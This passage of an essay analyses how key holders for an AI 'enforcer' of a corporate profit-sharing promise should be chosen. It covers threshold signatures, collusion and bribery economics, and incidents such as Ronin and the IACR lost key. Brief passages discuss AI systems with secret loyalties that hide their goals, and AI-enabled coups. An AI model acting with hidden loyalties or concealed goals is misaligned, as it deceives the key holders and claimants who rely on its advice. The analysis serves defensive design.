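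Chainflip also replaced its key every three days. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) puts the last replacement before the theft at 4:53 p.m. on 18 November, New York time, and the bitcoin left at 1:41 a.m. on the 21st. An attacker stealing 100 shares one by one in that time would have needed a new one every 34 minutes. A single flaw common to many validators seems more likely. Molly White, who keeps a log of cryptocurrency failures, quotes Chainflip's statement that it had "identified the mechanism of key exposure", but the company's first report did not explain that mechanism. Both thefts fitted inside one three-day cycle, so frequent replacement did not prevent either of them.

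Unlike in these networks, nobody could become one of the enforcer's nine holders by posting a bond. But the company picks three of the nine, so a participant with a motive to cheat is there from the start. If the scheme had a flaw like THORChain's, one of the company's holders might approve a new version of the enforcer alone, and the approval would look as if six holders had given it. A multisignature would reveal the fraud, because the other five signatures would be missing.

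A flaw shared by all the holders can be a much greater risk than separate thefts. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the nine holders has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that six or more lose theirs is about one in 870,000. If their shared software also has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that gives one participant the whole key, the total risk becomes about 1%, nearly 9,000 times higher. Raising the threshold from six to seven barely changes it.

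THORChain is considering vaults that need two signatures, each from a different kind of cryptography. If each had a 1% chance of failing and the flaws were unrelated, both would fail one time in 10,000. Nine holders with ordinary signatures can go further by buying their devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one device exposes only the votes of the holders who use it, though they would all still rely on the same program to count the signatures. Multisignatures can still fail. THORChain lists compromised multisignature signers and careless operators among the causes of most losses in its industry, and a signer whose key is secure can still approve something other than what they think they are approving.

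## Set the number of consents required

Whether the nine holders sign jointly or separately, somebody has to decide how many of them must consent. Any group that meets this threshold can break the promise. If too many holders lose their keys, drop out of contact or refuse, the rest can't approve anything and the system freezes. Raising the threshold from six to seven means that seven holders must agree to break the promise instead of six, but it takes only three missing or unwilling holders, rather than four, to freeze the system.

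### Nine holders with invented odds

Suppose each of the nine holders has a 20% chance of being corruptible, meaning that the company could somehow get it to consent to a breach. Each also has a 5% chance of being unavailable when the others need it, and the holders fail independently of one another.

Under a 6-of-9 rule, a corrupt quorum exists if six or more holders are corruptible. There are 84 possible groups of six, and each has a 0.2⁶ × 0.8³ chance of being exactly the corruptible holders, for a total of 0.275%. Seven, eight or nine corruptible holders add 0.031%. The same method gives the chance of a freeze, which happens when four or more holders are unavailable.

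| Consents required | Smallest group that can block | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Chance of a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.96% | 0.003% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.31% | 0.064% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.031% | 0.84% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.002% | 7.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.00005% | 37% |

The odds in the table are invented, and only the pattern matters. Each extra consent makes a corrupt quorum several times less likely and a freeze several times more likely. Both risks are small near the middle of the table. The last two added consents give very little extra protection against corruption, because hardly any risk was left, but they raise the chance of a freeze from under 1% to more than a third.

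The figures in the freeze column depend heavily on how much time the holders have to act. If a repair must happen within a day, and each holder has a 20% chance of being unreachable that day, a 6-of-9 system fails to act 8.6% of the time and a 7-of-9 system 26% of the time.

Requiring only five consents still keeps the risk of a corrupt quorum below 2%. That would easily satisfy the public in the company's example, who need only a 40% chance of being paid. But the estimate is this low because it assumes the holders are independent, and the company's own three holders would hardly be independent.

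Adding holders can reduce both risks. With fifteen holders and a threshold of ten, the same proportion as six of nine, the chance of a corrupt quorum falls to 0.011% and the chance of a freeze to 0.005%. The gain depends on finding six more holders as honest, careful and independent as the first nine.

### The cryptologists' lost key

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly body whose members study encryption, elected three directors and four officers online using Helios, an open-source voting system that keeps ballots encrypted. A committee of three ran the election, according to IACR's notice, and its members also acted as trustees, each holding part of the key material needed to decrypt the result.

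All three trustees had to take part, a rule that IACR (2025) explained was meant to stop any two of them from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes. After voting closed, two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost his private key, in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could recover the result, so on 21 November the association voided the election and began a new one with the same candidates and electoral roll.

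The association changed the rule to two of three for the second vote, according to Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, and Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association also promised clearer written procedures for trustees, and the trustee who had lost his key resigned and was replaced. The rerun seems to have worked. A press release from RSAC (2026), which runs a large security conference, names Allison Bishop, formerly the association's vice president, as its president the following March.

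heise online's *WTF* describes the new rule as a slight weakening of security. Whether it is slight depends on the trustees. With the odds used above, moving from three of three to two of three cuts the chance of a freeze from 14% to 0.7% but raises the chance of collusion from 0.8% to 10%. If each trustee has only a 1% chance of being corruptible, which seems closer to the mark for a committee of scholars, the chance of collusion under the new rule is 0.03%, and the association gave up very little. Five trustees with a threshold of four would have beaten the original rule on both counts, even with the less flattering odds: 0.7% for collusion and 2.3% for a freeze.

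The mistake delayed the association by only a month because the voters could vote again. The claimants could not repeat their deal so easily. If the holders lost too many of the enforcer's keys, the only way forward would be to build a new enforcer. By then the company would already have its permits and profits, so it would be negotiating from the second step, where it gains by not paying.

Permanent key losses also add up. If each holder has a 2% chance a year of losing its key and nobody replaces it, there is a 6.5% chance that four or more of the nine will be gone after ten years, too many to reach six consents. Even two losses would mean that six of the remaining seven holders must consent, so any two could block a change. Backup copies make losses rarer, but each copy could be stolen. Over decades the nine will need a way to replace lost members, which raises the question of who controls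 the replacements.

### Breaking the promise by refusing to sign

The effect of a freeze on the claimants depends on what the enforcer does when nobody authorizes anything. If it keeps paying them a fifth of profits until a quorum changes that, a freeze protects them. For example, if the company has persuaded two of the neutral holders and the third loses its key before agreeing, the company can no longer reach a quorum without winning over one of the claimants' holders, so the payments continue.

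The opposite happens if the enforcer needs regular consent to keep running. Suppose six of nine holders must sign each quarterly payment. Any four can then end the payments by not signing, and the company already has three. If each holder has the same 20% chance of siding with the company, four or more would do so 8.6% of the time, which is 28 times the chance of a corrupt quorum of six. Raising the threshold to seven would make this worse, because the company's three could stop the payments without any help.

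Refusing is also easier to excuse than signing. Someone who approves a version of the enforcer that pays nothing leaves a signature on it, at least under a multisignature, but someone who doesn't sign can say the key is lost, the lawyers are still reading, or the figures need another look. The cryptologists' election page showed publicly which trustee had not supplied a part. Nothing suggests the loss was deliberate, but the page would have looked the same if a trustee had refused.

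Few designers would deliberately require six parties to sign every payment. Maintenance is more likely to create a need for regular consent, for example if the certificate that identifies the enforcer to the bank expires each year, or if the enforcer has to move to new machines when the old ones wear out. Some designers may also want an AI system's permission to run to lapse unless people renew it, so that a faulty system stops by itself. This is a sensible precaution for many systems, but with an enforcer it lets anyone who can block the renewal renege.

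A high threshold should therefore apply to changes and never to ordinary payments, which should need no consent at all. Where renewal is unavoidable, its threshold should be low, for example three of nine, so that the claimants' holders can meet it alone, as with a restart. The enforcer would then stop only if at least seven holders refused, which has a 0.031% chance on the odds above. However, three holders could also keep a faulty enforcer running against the wishes of the other six, so it needs a separate way to be stopped in an emergency.

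### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In their 1962 book on constitutions, *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock ask how a rational person would choose a group's decision rule before knowing which side of later decisions they will be on. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* assigns two costs to every rule.

When a rule requires more people to agree, each person expects to lose less from decisions others make against their interest. This expected loss reaches zero at unanimity, because nothing can happen without the person's own consent. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise with the number required, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected loss and the time and effort of reaching agreement.

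Buchanan and Tullock attribute the steep rise to bargaining more than to lost time. If a group needs only some of its members and one of them demands exorbitant terms, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity, every member's consent is essential, so each can hold out for the entire gain. They expect the rewards to go to whoever is most stubborn, and many useful agreements never to happen.

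Suppose a merger has made the enforcer's definition of profit obsolete, and a new definition would save $1 billion a year in disputes. Under a 9-of-9 rule, each holder could demand most of the $1 billion for its signature. Under a 6-of-9 rule, a proposer needs only six holders and can ignore the three greediest. Buchanan and Tullock point out that this makes it easier to get a given number of consents from a larger group than from a group of exactly that size, where everybody must agree.

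The spare holders help only if they might consent. If the new definition would also raise the company's payments, its three holders will probably refuse. The 6-of-9 rule then works as a 6-of-6 rule among the other holders, any one of whom can block the change.

Suppose a breach would cost the claimants $20 billion, and a freeze would cost them either $1 billion, because a repair comes late, or $20 billion, because the enforcer stops working altogether. Multiplying each cost by its chance in the table above gives the expected loss.

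| Consents required | Expected loss if a freeze costs $1 billion | Expected loss if a freeze costs $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $392 million | $392 million |
| 6 | $62 million | $74 million |
| 7 | $15 million | $173 million |
| 8 | $72 million | $1.4 billion |
| 9 | $370 million | $7.4 billion |

The best threshold is seven consents if a freeze costs less than about $7.1 billion, or 36% of the cost of a breach, and six if it costs between that and the full cost of a breach. This calculation includes only absent holders. It leaves out bargaining and deliberate refusal, which would add to the cost of higher thresholds, and holders acting together, which would add to the cost of lower ones.

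Buchanan and Tullock think different decisions need different rules. When a decision would take away people's existing rights, they expect a rational person to insist on something close to unanimity and accept the delay. They think a lower threshold is enough for the ordinary business of government. Their example of a demanding rule comes from American towns where a fifth of the property owners in an area can object to an exception to the zoning plan. Among nine key holders, a fifth rounds up to two, which corresponds to a threshold of eight. But a key holder who doesn't respond counts as refusing, while the neighbours have to actively object.

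Cutting the public's share from a fifth to a tenth clearly belongs with the decisions that take away rights. Moving the enforcer to identical machines in another building looks like ordinary business, and five consents might be enough. But if someone can slip new weights or a new definition of profit into this "maintenance", five consents are also enough to break the promise. A lower threshold is safe only for actions that the machine itself prevents from affecting what the enforcer pays.

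They also find that a simple majority is nothing special, because 51% is not much better than 49%. For keys, though, the halfway point matters, because if four of nine holders could approve a new version of the enforcer, two separate groups of four could approve contradictory versions on the same day. If five must approve, any two quorums share at least one member, and if six must approve, they share at least three.

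The theory is weakest where the enforcer most needs it, when the holders vote on whether the company must keep paying. According to the same chapter, the reasoning has little relevance where people can predict lasting coalitions and one of them starts with a clear advantage. People accept a fair rule because they don't know whether they will be in the majority or the minority next time, but the company knows which side it will be on in that vote.

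### Six or seven

The choice between six and seven consents matters more than you would expect from the odds, because the company and the claimants each pick three of the nine holders. Under 6-of-9, either side can reach the threshold with its own three holders and the three neutrals. Under 7-of-9, it also needs someone from the other side, so the claimants' three could block any breach and the company's three could block any repair.

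The argument for seven is that a breach is harder to undo than a delay. A group that has approved an enforcer that pays nothing can also refuse to restore the old one, while an absent key holder often comes back. The promise is also close to a property right, and Buchanan and Tullock expect people to demand near-unanimity for decisions about such rights. Before the deal, the company also has some reason to offer a high threshold, since it needs the public to believe the promise.

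However, a promise can lose its value even if nobody changes its wording. Suppose the company moves $60 billion of its $100 billion in profits to a new subsidiary that the original definition doesn't cover. The enforcer still pays out a fifth of the profits the definition covers, but that is now $8 billion instead of $20 billion. The claimants and the neutrals all want to correct the definition, but they have six votes and need seven. The company keeps an extra $12 billion for each year that its three holders refuse. They would also have a reason to refuse to correct an honest mistake in the original text if it favoured the company.

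Going back to six consents solves this only if all three neutrals are willing to act, and it would again let the company and the neutrals end the payments together. Another option is to keep seven and have the enforcer go on paying the last undisputed amount, $20 billion, until seven holders approve a new definition. The company would then gain nothing by stalling. But if its profits really had fallen to $40 billion, it would owe half of them, and the claimants' three holders would have a reason to refuse a new definition.

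It would be fairer to pay the undisputed $8 billion and put the other $12 billion into an account that neither side can touch until seven holders agree how to divide it. Stalling would then hurt both sides, although not equally, because a company with $80 billion left can wait longer than a claimant country that was counting on the money for its hospitals.

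## Choose the key holders and test which coalitions would gain from a breach

The last section treated corruption as random, giving each holder a 20% chance of being corruptible. A company that wanted to stop paying would instead look for the six holders who would lose least by helping, and offer them part of the savings. Whether that works depends on what a breach is worth, what each holder would lose by it, and whether the plotters could trust one another.

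### Where the power goes

Splitting the key means the company can no longer break the promise alone. The argument that this only moves the power to renege, so that every group of six holders now has it, rests on five premises:

1. A group smaller than all nine holders can approve a change to the enforcer.
2. The change can reduce or redirect what the enforcer pays.
3. The people who approve the change can divide the proceeds among themselves.
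4. The proceeds are larger than what the cheapest quorum would lose by breaking faith.
5. The members of that quorum can find one another, and can trust one another for long enough to sign.

If all five are true, at least one quorum would gain from a breach, and the company can buy back the power it gave up.

Designers can avoid the first premise by requiring all nine consents, but at the odds used earlier, that rule has a 37% chance of freezing the system. They can weaken the second by having the machine reject any version that pays less than a fifth of profit, but a quorum could still redefine profit. If the machine also protected that definition, the holders couldn't update it to cover earnings that move to a new subsidiary. Holders who can keep the promise up to date can therefore, to a large extent, also break it. The other three premises depend on who the holders are.

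### Nobody in a quorum is indispensable

Any quorum of six holders could break the promise without the company by rewriting the enforcer to send the claimants' money to their own accounts. Suppose the redirected payments are worth 100 to them and, for now, that a holder loses nothing by breaking the promise.

However the nine holders divide the 100, at least one of them gets a positive share. The other eight are more than enough for a quorum, so they can sign a version that leaves that holder out and split the extra share among themselves, making all eight better off. The same is true of the new division and every one after it. Keeping the promise isn't stable either, because it gives the holders nothing and any six could do better. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by acting for itself, and here that set is empty.

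With an equal split, each holder gets 11.1. Six of them can drop the other three and take 16.7 each. The excluded three can then offer 20 each to three of the six and keep 13.3 each for themselves. Whatever the split, some group of six can agree on another that gives each of them more.

The proof holds for any threshold below nine. Under a 9-of-9 rule, every holder has a veto because no quorum can form without them. No smaller group can cut anyone out, but all nine would still take the money if each of them gained. Giving one of the claimants' holders a veto under the 6-of-9 rule doesn't protect the promise either. The one stable division then gives the veto holder the whole 100. The company would know exactly whom to approach, though it would have to pay that person more.

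### What a breach costs the plotters

Most people who hold a key in trust would lose something by misusing it. They might face prosecution, lose a position or a deposit, or feel ashamed. Whether a coalition would gain from a breach depends on the combined losses of the quorum with the least to lose.

In the company's example, breaking the promise raises its income from $80 billion to $95 billion a year, after accounting for the cost of lawsuits and bad press. If the company values a dollar next year at 85 cents today, an extra $15 billion a year forever is worth $15 billion ÷ 0.15, or $100 billion. Suppose a breach would cost each of the company's three key holders $2 billion, each of the three neutral holders $10 billion, and each of the claimants' three holders $30 billion.

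| Consents required | Cheapest quorum (billions) | If claimants take two company seats | If all nine have equal costs of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 92 | 84 |
| 7 | 66 | 122 | 98 |
| 8 | 96 | 152 | 112 |
| 9 | 126 | 182 | 126 |

With the original nine key holders, a breach is profitable if it requires six, seven or eight of them to consent, and only a requirement that all nine consent deters it. If six must consent, the company could compensate those six in full and still have $64 billion left.

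Changing the holders helps more than changing the threshold. If the claimants take two of the company's seats, getting seven consents would cost $122 billion and the breach would no longer pay. But the claimants would then have five seats to the company's one. With two neutrals, they could vote to raise the public's share from a fifth to two fifths, and few of their representatives would be ashamed to do it. The test has to cover gains to the claimants as well as gains to the company, and the company will check this before it signs.

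The last column has the same total cost as the first, $126 billion, but spreads it evenly, so requiring eight consents is enough to deter a breach. The same total deters less when it is spread unevenly, because a plotter can avoid the expensive holders. A quorum of seven can leave out the two claimants' representatives, so they add nothing to its cost, however honest they are.

The calculation also assumes that the plotters can divide the prize as they like. *TEE-BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025), which models collusion among cloud companies that jointly guard a secret, assumes instead that colluders split the prize equally. The plot then fails if any member it needs would lose more than an equal share. In the nine-holder example, seven plotters would get $14.3 billion each, so the claimants' representative, who would lose $30 billion, refuses. Requiring seven consents therefore deters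 the breach if shares must be equal, but nine are needed if shares can vary. Rules that stop holders from receiving side payments could thus deter a breach as well as requiring two more consents would. Such rules are hard to enforce, because a side payment can be a data centre in the right region or a well-paid job some years later.

These assumed costs are high. A large bank or a government could conceivably lose $10 billion or $30 billion, but a person could not. If the nine were officials who would each lose $50 million by a breach, bribing all of them would cost $450 million, less than half a percent of the prize.

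### When the prize grows

The costs in the table are fixed, but the gain from a breach grows with the company's profits. If profits rose to $500 billion a year and lawsuits and bad press still cost $5 billion a year, the company would gain $95 billion a year by withholding the public's fifth. Those gains are worth $633 billion today, five times what all nine original holders would lose together. Even the improved arrangement, with five seats for the claimants and seven consents, stops deterring a breach once profits pass about $117 billion, an increase of only 17%.

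*When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem on blockchains. Some networks hide pending trades by encrypting them to a committee, which decrypts each batch only after its order is final. A quorum of the committee could secretly sell its ability to decrypt to a trader. If the committee keeps using the same key, the buyer can read every later batch too. The paper proves that a one-time penalty deters such a quorum exactly when the penalty is at least as large as the discounted value of everything the sale exposes. Without discounting, the minimum penalty is forty times as large for a sale that exposes forty equal rounds as for a sale that exposes one.

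A single approval to rewrite the enforcer works like the sale of a long-lived key, because it affects every later payment. Expected growth also makes a breach worth more today. If the company expects its gain from a breach to rise by 10% a year, the breach is worth 15 ÷ (1 − 0.85 × 1.1), or $231 billion, before profits have grown at all. At 18% a year the sum has no limit, and no finite one-time penalty is enough. No company grows that fast for ever, but the designers have to set the penalty before anyone knows when the growth will stop.

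On a blockchain, one remedy is to change keys often, so that a sale affects only one period. The enforcer could copy this by making every approved change lapse after a year and automatically restoring the original promise. A breach would then be worth $15 billion, less than the $36 billion that the six holders with the least to lose would forfeit. However, Lin and colleagues assume that a group caught selling its key has no further role. If the same six kept their seats and could sign again each year without losing anything more, the breach would again be worth $100 billion. Useful repairs would also need a fresh quorum every year, so four holders could undo them by refusing to sign.

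The other remedy is a penalty that lasts as long as the breach. For example, each signer could owe a fixed fraction of whatever the claimants failed to receive that year. The penalty would then grow with the company, provided the signers could pay it. If seven holders had to cover the original prize with equal deposits, each would need $14.3 billion. Once profits had grown to $500 billion, each would need $90 billion. Few institutions have that much to lose, and those that do are mostly governments and the largest companies, some of which will have made promises of their own they would like to escape.

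The numbers in *TEE-BFT*, a paper by three researchers at the blockchain company Subzero Labs, look more reassuring. The paper considers five cloud providers, any three of which could collude. It assumes a 15% chance of detection, in line with a 1991 estimate that a price-fixing cartel ran a 13% to 17% risk of getting caught in a year. A provider caught colluding would lose $135 billion in market value. On these assumptions, the paper concludes that the arrangement could safely guard $1.19 trillion. But that figure also assumes that thieves could take only 6% of the value before others noticed and reacted, and someone who rewrites the enforcer could take all of it. Replacing 6% with 100% in the paper's formula lowers the safe amount to about $71 billion, less than the prize in the example.

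Their model also assumes that detection stops a plot, so a group that gets caught loses the prize. A quorum that rewrote the enforcer could keep the money even after the claimants noticed. However, a multisignature identifies everyone who signed a visible breach. If three providers were each certain to lose $135 billion, they would lose $405 billion between them. The claimants' best protection is therefore a holder that has a great deal to lose and cannot hide its signature.

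However large the prize grows, the holders cannot renege if enough of them would refuse at any price. Blocking a breach takes three such holders under the 7-of-9 rule and four under the 6-of-9 rule. This protection lasts only while those holders keep their seats and remain unwilling. Nobody can verify in advance that they would refuse, and a person who can't be bought might still give in to a threat against their family. The same few holders could also block every repair.

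### Plotting in secret

The calculation so far assumes that plotters can meet, agree and act in secret. That is difficult in practice, which is the best reason to think that a quorum rule does more than relocate power. If each of the three neutrals has a 20% chance of being corruptible, the chance that all three will agree is 0.8%. A company that approached all three at once would almost certainly meet at least one refusal, and whoever refused could go to the police.

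Detection also becomes more likely as the group grows. In their base case, Shamis and colleagues assume that each plotter has an independent chance of about 5.3% of exposing the plot, so the total chance is 15% with three plotters, 28% with six and 32% with seven. But under the 6-of-9 rule, the company's own three holders need no recruiting. Only the three outsiders add to the risk, so the chance of exposure stays near 15%.

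In the same model, a holder who expects the others to refuse does best to refuse too, even when all would profit by colluding. The first holder to propose a breach takes a risk and gains nothing until enough others join. Designers can strengthen this deterrent by paying informers. In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019), collusion fails to form when every member would do better by exposing the others.

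With nine holders, a quorum of six has $64 billion left after covering its members' losses, or $10.7 billion each. If the reward for the first informer is larger than that, no division of the prize can satisfy all six. If seven must consent, a reward of $4.9 billion is enough. The reward could come from the plotters' deposits. The informer needs time to act before the change takes effect, and a large reward might tempt someone to start a plot in order to report it.

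The 2019 analysis cannot rule out collusion between exactly two parties if each has invested about half of what a quorum requires. This case could arise under the 6-of-9 rule, because the company's three holders are half a quorum and three neutrals acting together would be the other half.

### Trusting the other plotters

Plotters also have to worry about what their partners will do afterwards. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a group whose members can expel the others if they have enough combined power, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Suppose three people have power 3, 4 and 5, and expelling someone takes a majority of the total power. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one therefore has reason not to join in, and all three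 stay. The economists call such a group self-enforcing.

Holders who plot to rewrite the enforcer face a problem similar to the claimants'. If six of them rewrite it and agree to share the proceeds over twenty years, the 6-of-9 rule still applies the next day. Three of them could join the three holders they left out and vote for a better deal. Because the core is empty, some group of six could always gain by changing the split, so a cautious holder might decline a share that could disappear within a month.

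However, the plotters can use the same tool that the claimants relied on. The new version of the enforcer could pay each plotter a fixed share automatically and require nine consents for any later change, which would bind the plotters to one another as the original was supposed to bind the company. The company could also pay the holders when they sign, so that nobody has to wait for the money. The argument that plotters won't trust each other therefore becomes weaker as AI enforcers become more trustworthy.

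Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that rulers have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse, and that advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. The same change inside key-holding institutions could let fewer people carry out a breach. Today a bank's director who wanted to misuse its key would probably need an engineer and a lawyer, either of whom might object. If AI systems did both jobs at every institution and obeyed its director, a breach that required six institutions' consent would need only six people. This scenario requires AI well beyond what existed in 2025, but the enforcer is supposed to last for decades.

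### What a claimants' representative sells for

The claimants lose more from a breach than the company gains, because the money spent on lawsuits and bad press goes to neither side. At the same discount rate, their loss of $20 billion a year has a present value of $133 billion. They would therefore benefit from outbidding the company, but three representatives hold their keys. A representative's price depends on what that person or institution would lose, which is $30 billion in the example. Under the 7-of-9 rule, the company needs only one of the three, so it can buy the signature it needs for a little over $30 billion, even though the breach costs the claimants $133 billion.

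Giving the decision to the claimants doesn't obviously raise the price of buying approval. Suppose 100 million people each receive $200 a year and vote on proposed changes. A single vote would almost never decide the outcome, so many people might sell theirs for $20. Buying 51 million votes would cost about $1 billion, a fifteenth of what the company gains in one year.

In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) describe this effect in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which keep their rules and treasury in programs on a blockchain and usually decide by token vote. They argue that buying a given number of votes from many small holders is cheaper than buying them from a few large ones, because large holders know that their votes matter. Spreading power widely therefore makes corrupting an election more complicated but can make it cheaper.

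Secret ballots help defend ordinary elections against vote buying because the buyer can't check how the seller voted, so the seller can take the money and vote as they please. But in a DAO, a program can verify the vote and release the payment, and open marketplaces such as Votium already trade votes this way, according to *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025). A referendum with a secret ballot would be much harder to buy than a token vote, so it is a promising way to obtain consent for one of the claimants' keys, though it would be far too slow for most repairs.

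Open vote buying leaves a record, but Austgen and colleagues built a prototype of a "dark DAO", a program that buys votes while hiding who sold them. It runs inside the kind of protected hardware described earlier and pays sellers only if they vote as instructed. They don't consider it a current threat, since most DAOs have a few dominant holders whom a briber could contact directly, but they regard it as realistic for the future.

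With only nine key holders, a briber can also make private calls. A hidden marketplace would help plotters who don't trust each other. Each holder could offer a signature that the program releases only when five others have done the same, so nobody would have to go first or know who the others were. The holders would still have to trust the hardware, because the physical attacks that let a host forge attestations could also let the host learn who had sold and blackmail them.

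### Holders who give in together

Under the 6-of-9 rule, the chance of a corrupt quorum is 0.31% if each holder independently has a 20% chance of giving in. If three of the holders always act together, it rises to about 2%, because there is a 20% chance that all three give in at once, and a quorum then needs only three of the other six.

| Who acts together | 6 consents | 7 consents |
|---|---|---|
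| Nobody | 0.31% | 0.031% |
| Three holders, with a 20% chance of giving in | 2.0% | 0.34% |
| The company's three, who always consent | 9.9% | 1.7% |
| The company's three always, and the neutral three together | 21% | 9.8% |

The third row is probably closest to the scheme as designed, because the company's holders would have no reason to refuse the company. The fourth row describes neutrals who share an interest, such as three universities that depend on the company for research money. The nine holders then offer little more protection than a single random draw with a 21% chance of failure.

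Austgen and colleagues suggest a way to find such groups. They treat voters who prefer the same outcome in every vote as one bloc, however strongly each voter feels, and measure how much power the largest bloc has. They put apathetic voters in a bloc of their own. For the enforcer, designers could list ten plausible disputes, such as a merger, a recession or a new tax, and ask which side each candidate would take. The answers would be partly guesswork, because the preferences behind a vote aren't directly visible, but three candidates who agree on all ten disputes shouldn't count as three independent key holders.

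The largest known failure of this kind was the theft from the bridge to Ronin, a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. People used the bridge to move money on and off the blockchain, and any withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validator keys. On 23 March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, together worth roughly $600 million at the time.

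Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attackers got in by deceiving one employee and reached all four from inside the company's systems. They needed one more signature. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had asked Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the game, for help with a surge of users, and Axie DAO let the company sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The attackers used it to obtain the fifth signature.

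In effect, one company controlled a quorum, and probably nobody there had noticed. If nine independent operators each had a 5% chance of a break-in, the chance of losing five keys would be 0.003%. Because one company could produce all five signatures, a single break-in there was enough. If the chance of that was also 5%, the risk was about 1,500 times higher.

The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind, which is the usual reason for a low threshold. The company raised it to eight, as Fortune (2022) also reported. Had the threshold been eight from the start, the attackers would have needed three more signatures, but a company running four validators could have frozen everyone's money by itself.

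Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause and promised to add more. This explanation is only partly convincing, because nine validators run by separate organisations would have forced the attackers to break into five organisations. Chainflip had up to 150 validators when thieves emptied its vault. For the enforcer, the number that matters is how many separate organisations an attacker would have to defeat, and a favour between colleagues can change it.

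Key holders may also depend on the same adviser. Suppose six of them ask one AI system whether a proposed version of the enforcer is a harmless repair, and sign if it approves. If there is a 2% chance that the adviser's maker has trained it to favour the company, the chance of a corrupt quorum rises from 0.31% to 2.3%. If seven consents are required, it rises from 0.031% to 1%. The six would be honest, so nobody would need to bribe them, and they would lose little when the truth came out.

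This is plausible because the promisor is an AI company whose own model may be the best available for the job. Forethought warns that developers could build systems with secret loyalties that are very hard to detect, and cites demonstrations of models that hide their goals until they can act on them. It recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Key holders could do the same, with no more than two relying on any one firm and none relying on the promisor.

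### Choosing the nine

Designers can turn these calculations into a procedure for choosing holders, best followed before anyone creates a key:

- Estimate what a breach would gain the company if its profits grew tenfold, and use that as the prize. Then do the same for a breach that favours the claimants.
- For each candidate, estimate what taking part would cost them and multiply it by the chance that anyone could prove they did. A loss of $30 billion with a one-in-three chance of proof counts as $10 billion.
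- Put candidates into one group if they share an owner, a main funder, a government, an IT supplier or an AI adviser. Find the smallest number of groups that can form a quorum, and reject any list on which two groups are enough.
- Add up the costs of the cheapest quorum. If the total is below the prize, replace the cheapest holder in it first, because a better holder elsewhere on the list changes nothing.
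- Look for a blocking group whose members would refuse at any price, drawn from different countries and professions. Ask the company and the claimants separately whom they would try to bribe.
- Require each holder to publish every permission it has given others to sign or act for it, with an expiry date, and check the list each year.
- Ask each holder to post a deposit that grows with the payments, and offer part of it to the first person who reports a plot.

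## Give a board a say, and find out who can overrule the board

Most of the nine key holders would have to be institutions, because few individuals have enough to lose. An institution's board makes the decision, and an employee who keeps the device signs. The claimants therefore need to know how effective a board's refusal would be, and who could replace the directors if they refused.

### What happens to someone who ignores a board

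If the enforcer's machine needs six signatures and receives five, it doesn't load the new version, even if the company objects. A board's refusal doesn't stop the machine in this way. If the directors vote against cutting the public's share and an engineer with access cuts it anyway, the public gets less money. The board can then dismiss the engineer, sue, or tell the newspapers. Most employees obey because they expect to be punished otherwise, but the penalty comes after the act and depends on a court or an employer stronger than the culprit.

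A board can exercise more judgment than key holders can. A key holder can only sign or not sign, while a board can question the people who want a change, approve part of it, or ask for a better version. A court can annul a resolution that directors passed for a bribe, but it can't recover a lost key. A board with the right to inspect the accounts can also object to false profit figures or diverted revenue, which can happen without a signature from any of the nine key holders.

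### Tying the key to a resolution

The usual way to combine the two is a rule, in a contract or an institution's bylaws, that the employee signs only after the board has passed a written resolution. If each institution has seven directors who decide by majority, a proper approval under the 6-of-9 rule needs votes from at least 24 directors, but six employees with the devices could break the rule and sign without any board's approval.

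An employee who signs without a resolution breaks the rule, but the machine accepts the signature. The institution can disown the signature, which helps the claimants only if someone can still reverse the change. If the employee refuses to sign after the board has voted yes, the board can dismiss them, but they may leave with the device. The other holders would then have to register a new key.

One remedy is to split each institution's key among three people, for example its secretary, its head of security and an outside law firm, and require any two of them to sign. If each has an independent 5% chance of signing without authority, the chance of an improper signature falls from 5% to 0.7%. One person also can no longer block a proper signature.

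Another option is to give every director a key and have the machine count the directors' signatures, so that nobody can sign without the board. But the machine's list of directors may then differ from the legal one. If the shareholders replace the board, the machine still accepts the old directors' signatures until somebody updates its list. That delay protects the claimants if the company has just packed the board, but harms them if the old board was corrupt.

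A judge can also order directors to pass a resolution and an employee to sign it, and can jail them if they refuse. Spreading the holders across several countries makes that harder.

### Six questions for any board

A board that can say no is of little use to the claimants if the company can easily get a different board. Six questions show how easily it could:

- Who appoints the members?
- Who can remove them?
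- Who pays them and their staff?
- Who may amend the charter that gives them their powers?
- Who decides what information they see?
- Who can dissolve the board?

If the answer to any of these questions is the company, it may not need the board's consent. Company control of the charter is usually the worst case, because whoever can amend the charter can change the other five answers.

### OpenAI's five days

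OpenAI's board in 2023 did well on most of these questions. It ran a non-profit that controlled a profit-seeking company, its directors chose their own successors, and the investors had no vote. On 17 November that year, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

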